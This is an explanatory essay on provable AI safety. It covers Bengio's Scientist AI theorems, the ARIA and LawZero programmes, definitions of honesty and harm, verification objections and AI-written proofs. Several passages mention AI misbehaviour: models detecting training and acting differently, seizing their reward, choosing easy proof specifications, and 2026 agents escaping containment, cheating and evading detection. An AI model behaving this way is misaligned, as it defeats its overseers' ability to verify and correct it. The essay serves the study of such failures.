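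A guardrail outside the predictor then withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

### What the Scientist AI theorems establish

The ideal predictor starts with prior probabilities $P_0$ and updates them on the dataset $D$ by the rules of probability. Bengio and colleagues prove that this ideal is consequence-invariant in a precise sense. Let $\sigma$ be a relabelling of possible futures that changes neither the past nor any prior probability. For a statement $y$ and a context $x$,

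$$P_0(\sigma y\mid\sigma x,D)=\frac{P_0(\sigma y\wedge\sigma x\wedge D)}{P_0(\sigma x\wedge D)}=\frac{P_0(y\wedge x\wedge D)}{P_0(x\wedge D)}=P_0(y\mid x,D).$$

The middle step holds because the data come from the past, so the relabelling does not change them. The ideal predictor therefore treats two futures the same way if they differ only by such a relabelling.

This property is weaker than having no goals. Bengio and colleagues consider a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The published forecast influences the direction, and swapping up and down is a valid relabelling. An invariant predictor cannot always steer the number towards 5, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. But it can steer the number towards 0, which the swap leaves unchanged.

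A trained network only approximates the ideal, so another theorem concerns the networks that training may produce. It sorts all possible predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. At every training step,

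$$\Pr[\text{the predictor is dangerous}]\ \le\ C\,R.$$

The bound holds because the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most $CR$ by definition, so the average over all bands is also at most $CR$. If $R$ is one in a trillion and $C$ is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If $C$ is a trillion, the bound is 1, so it provides no guarantee.

The theorem does not give either number, but Bengio and colleagues argue informally that both are small. A predictor is dangerous in their sense only if it underestimates harm in a coordinated way, usually across many questions, and few random networks would do that. This rarity is not enough to rule out dangerous predictors, because accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks and training still finds them. The argument therefore depends heavily on $C$. Bengio and colleagues see no reason for training to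 favour dangerous predictors over others with the same loss, except by accident, because training never rewards outcomes in the world.

Compliance is also hard to show. As with differential privacy, an inspector cannot confirm it from the finished weights, and Bengio and colleagues say that testing the predictor's behaviour could not easily confirm it either. They leave for future work exactly how the formal symmetry relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

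*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the proposal does not adequately address the consequences of success. This objection is serious because the theorem excludes misuse, honest mistakes and agents that people build on top of the predictor. For example, a user could ask an honest predictor which of a thousand actions is most likely to achieve a harmful goal, and then take that action.

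### What ARIA and LawZero have produced

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, and runs until the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

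In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. ARIA also dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple's successor Nora Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

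The programme now funds open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. It also funds eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. ARIA lists another 22 projects on the underlying theory. A team studying drug supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes, but none of the programme's work described here is a gatekeeper for general-purpose AI.

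LawZero opened in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* LawZero's work on Scientist AI is still mostly theoretical. The 2026 safety argument sets requirements for the program that separates claims from facts, but includes no finished algorithm. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

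LawZero has also studied existing language models, in one case by disturbing a model's internal activity for a single sentence. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify which sentence it was, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use them to detect that it is in training. Such a model might behave differently in training than in use.

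### No exact definition of honesty or harm

Non-negative weights can guarantee monotonicity because monotonicity has an exact definition, but people have not agreed on an equally exact definition of honesty or harmlessness that captures what they want.

One possible definition of honesty is that an AI never makes a false claim, but a model that relied on a mistaken textbook would fail this test. Another definition is that an AI never says anything it believes to be false. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that verifying this would require a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. Even a true and sincere claim can mislead. A model asked whether a drug is safe might say that no patient died in the trial, without mentioning that the trial had only three patients.

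Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by having the predictor return a probability for the exact question asked. They call the predictor honest if its probability matches what the data support, even when the data are misleading. This definition suits a predictor but does not cover an assistant that decides what to mention.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that, under its strict definitions, an AI system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. It defines a system as safe if it never makes false claims, trusted if it is assumed to be safe, and generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability.

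Such a conflict can arise when a program asks the AI, "Will this program run forever?", then stops if the AI says yes and runs forever otherwise. Either answer would be false, so a safe AI must decline to answer, and the program runs forever. A person who trusts the AI to be safe can work this out and answer correctly, so the AI does not match human ability on this question. But an AI that declined such questions could still be very useful.

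Harm is even harder to define. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on detailed facts about the user and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers can use a measurable substitute, but a capable system may satisfy it in ways they did not intend. For example, an AI required to keep reported injuries low could discourage people from reporting them. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to the designers, and write that a definition that could withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

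Consensus sampling and domain certification avoid defining harm, but neither can guarantee by itself that an answer is harmless.

### Objections and replies

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) concludes that existing methods cannot achieve provable guarantees for safety-critical systems that use machine learning. Engineers use machine learning where they cannot program the behaviour directly, so they often lack a specification to verify. The systems work in open environments, such as city traffic, that engineers cannot fully describe in advance. Modern networks are too large for formal verification, and their failures are easy to find. Desirable properties such as robustness and accuracy can also conflict.

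The objection about size applies mainly to checking after training. Design constraints can avoid it, as they have for the certified image networks with billions of parameters. But a missing specification or an open environment is a problem for both kinds of proof.

Bensalem and colleagues instead propose statistical guarantees, which put an upper limit on the probability of failure in normal use. Engineers would establish these limits for the learned components and then derive a limit for the whole system. This requires knowing how often each kind of input occurs, which is another assumption about the world. The guarantee can fail if conditions change or an attacker chooses the inputs.

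Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal proofs need complete rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the current state of the world. Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates have mostly dismissed limits that engineers have understood for decades. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that the required modelling of biology would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

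Defenders reply that a guarantee can be useful without covering everything. Dalrymple and colleagues list narrow tasks, such as making a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials or a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. The synthesiser is feasible if it only has to refuse sequences on a fixed list, because a program can compare sequences exactly. Proving that the list contains every dangerous sequence would require the biology that Hatfield-Dodds considers out of reach.

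Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest conservative specifications, which are stricter than safety requires but easier to state. For example, engineers could require that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. But such rules can also forbid useful and harmless actions.

These proposals address the world's complexity by including uncertainty in the world model. The model can allow for a range of human behaviours instead of predicting exactly what a person will do, and the verifier must then prove safety for every behaviour in that range. A wider range is more likely to include what people actually do, but it makes the proof harder to find.

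Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker, because a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works, while the verifier's model must be accurate for every output the verifier approves. They are more convincing when they say that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. A world model at least makes these assumptions explicit, so regulators and critics can challenge them.

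### Cheaper proofs

Formal proof used to take too much work to be practical for most software. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years, or fewer than two lines per person per working day.

AI can now write code together with a proof that the code meets its specification. In a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into the proof language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. AI systems have also produced computer-checked proofs of famous open problems in mathematics. People do not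 have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a small, separate program checks every step.

But those mathematical problems already had exact statements, whereas for software someone has to decide what to prove. The zlib theorem does not guarantee that files get smaller, because it would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged. If an AI writes both the specification and the proof, and its training rewards finished proofs, it may learn to choose specifications that are easy to satisfy.

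Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, and ARIA funds tools to help people examine them. AI can also help, for example by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict. Premises about the world still need evidence, because a proof cannot show that a simulation matches the real aircraft or that engineers have thought of every way to cause harm.

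### Training good behaviour instead

Developers currently rely mainly on training models to behave well and then testing them. This works only if the good behaviour carries over to situations that did not occur in training.

Good test results do not guarantee that a model is safe. As Dalrymple and colleagues recount, ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A model can also learn a different goal from the one its developers intended. For example, a model rewarded through human feedback might learn to take control of the reward instead of doing what people want.

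Models trained with penalties for violating monotonicity could also violate it at points not sampled in training. Engineers can prevent this by switching to an architecture that guarantees monotonicity, but they have no architecture that guarantees good character.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. Some coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks. Bengio and colleagues argue that rewarding a model for the effects of its answers can create such goals, so they want to change the training rule.

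Training already produces useful general-purpose systems without an exact definition of harm. Neither Scientist AI nor Guaranteed Safe AI can replace those systems yet. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, but argues that building such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive and would not substitute for work on AI safety.

By-design proofs can protect against badly trained models. For example, engineers could prove that the software around an agent lets it send data only to approved addresses. The proof would hold whatever goals the agent had, though the agent could still send something harmful to an approved address.

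Researchers can also test some of Scientist AI's premises before anyone builds the full system. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking a predictor both whether a claim is true and whether someone would assert it, then repeating the questions with different wording and in other languages. If the answers about truth merely reflected what people say, the predictor would have failed to separate claims from facts.
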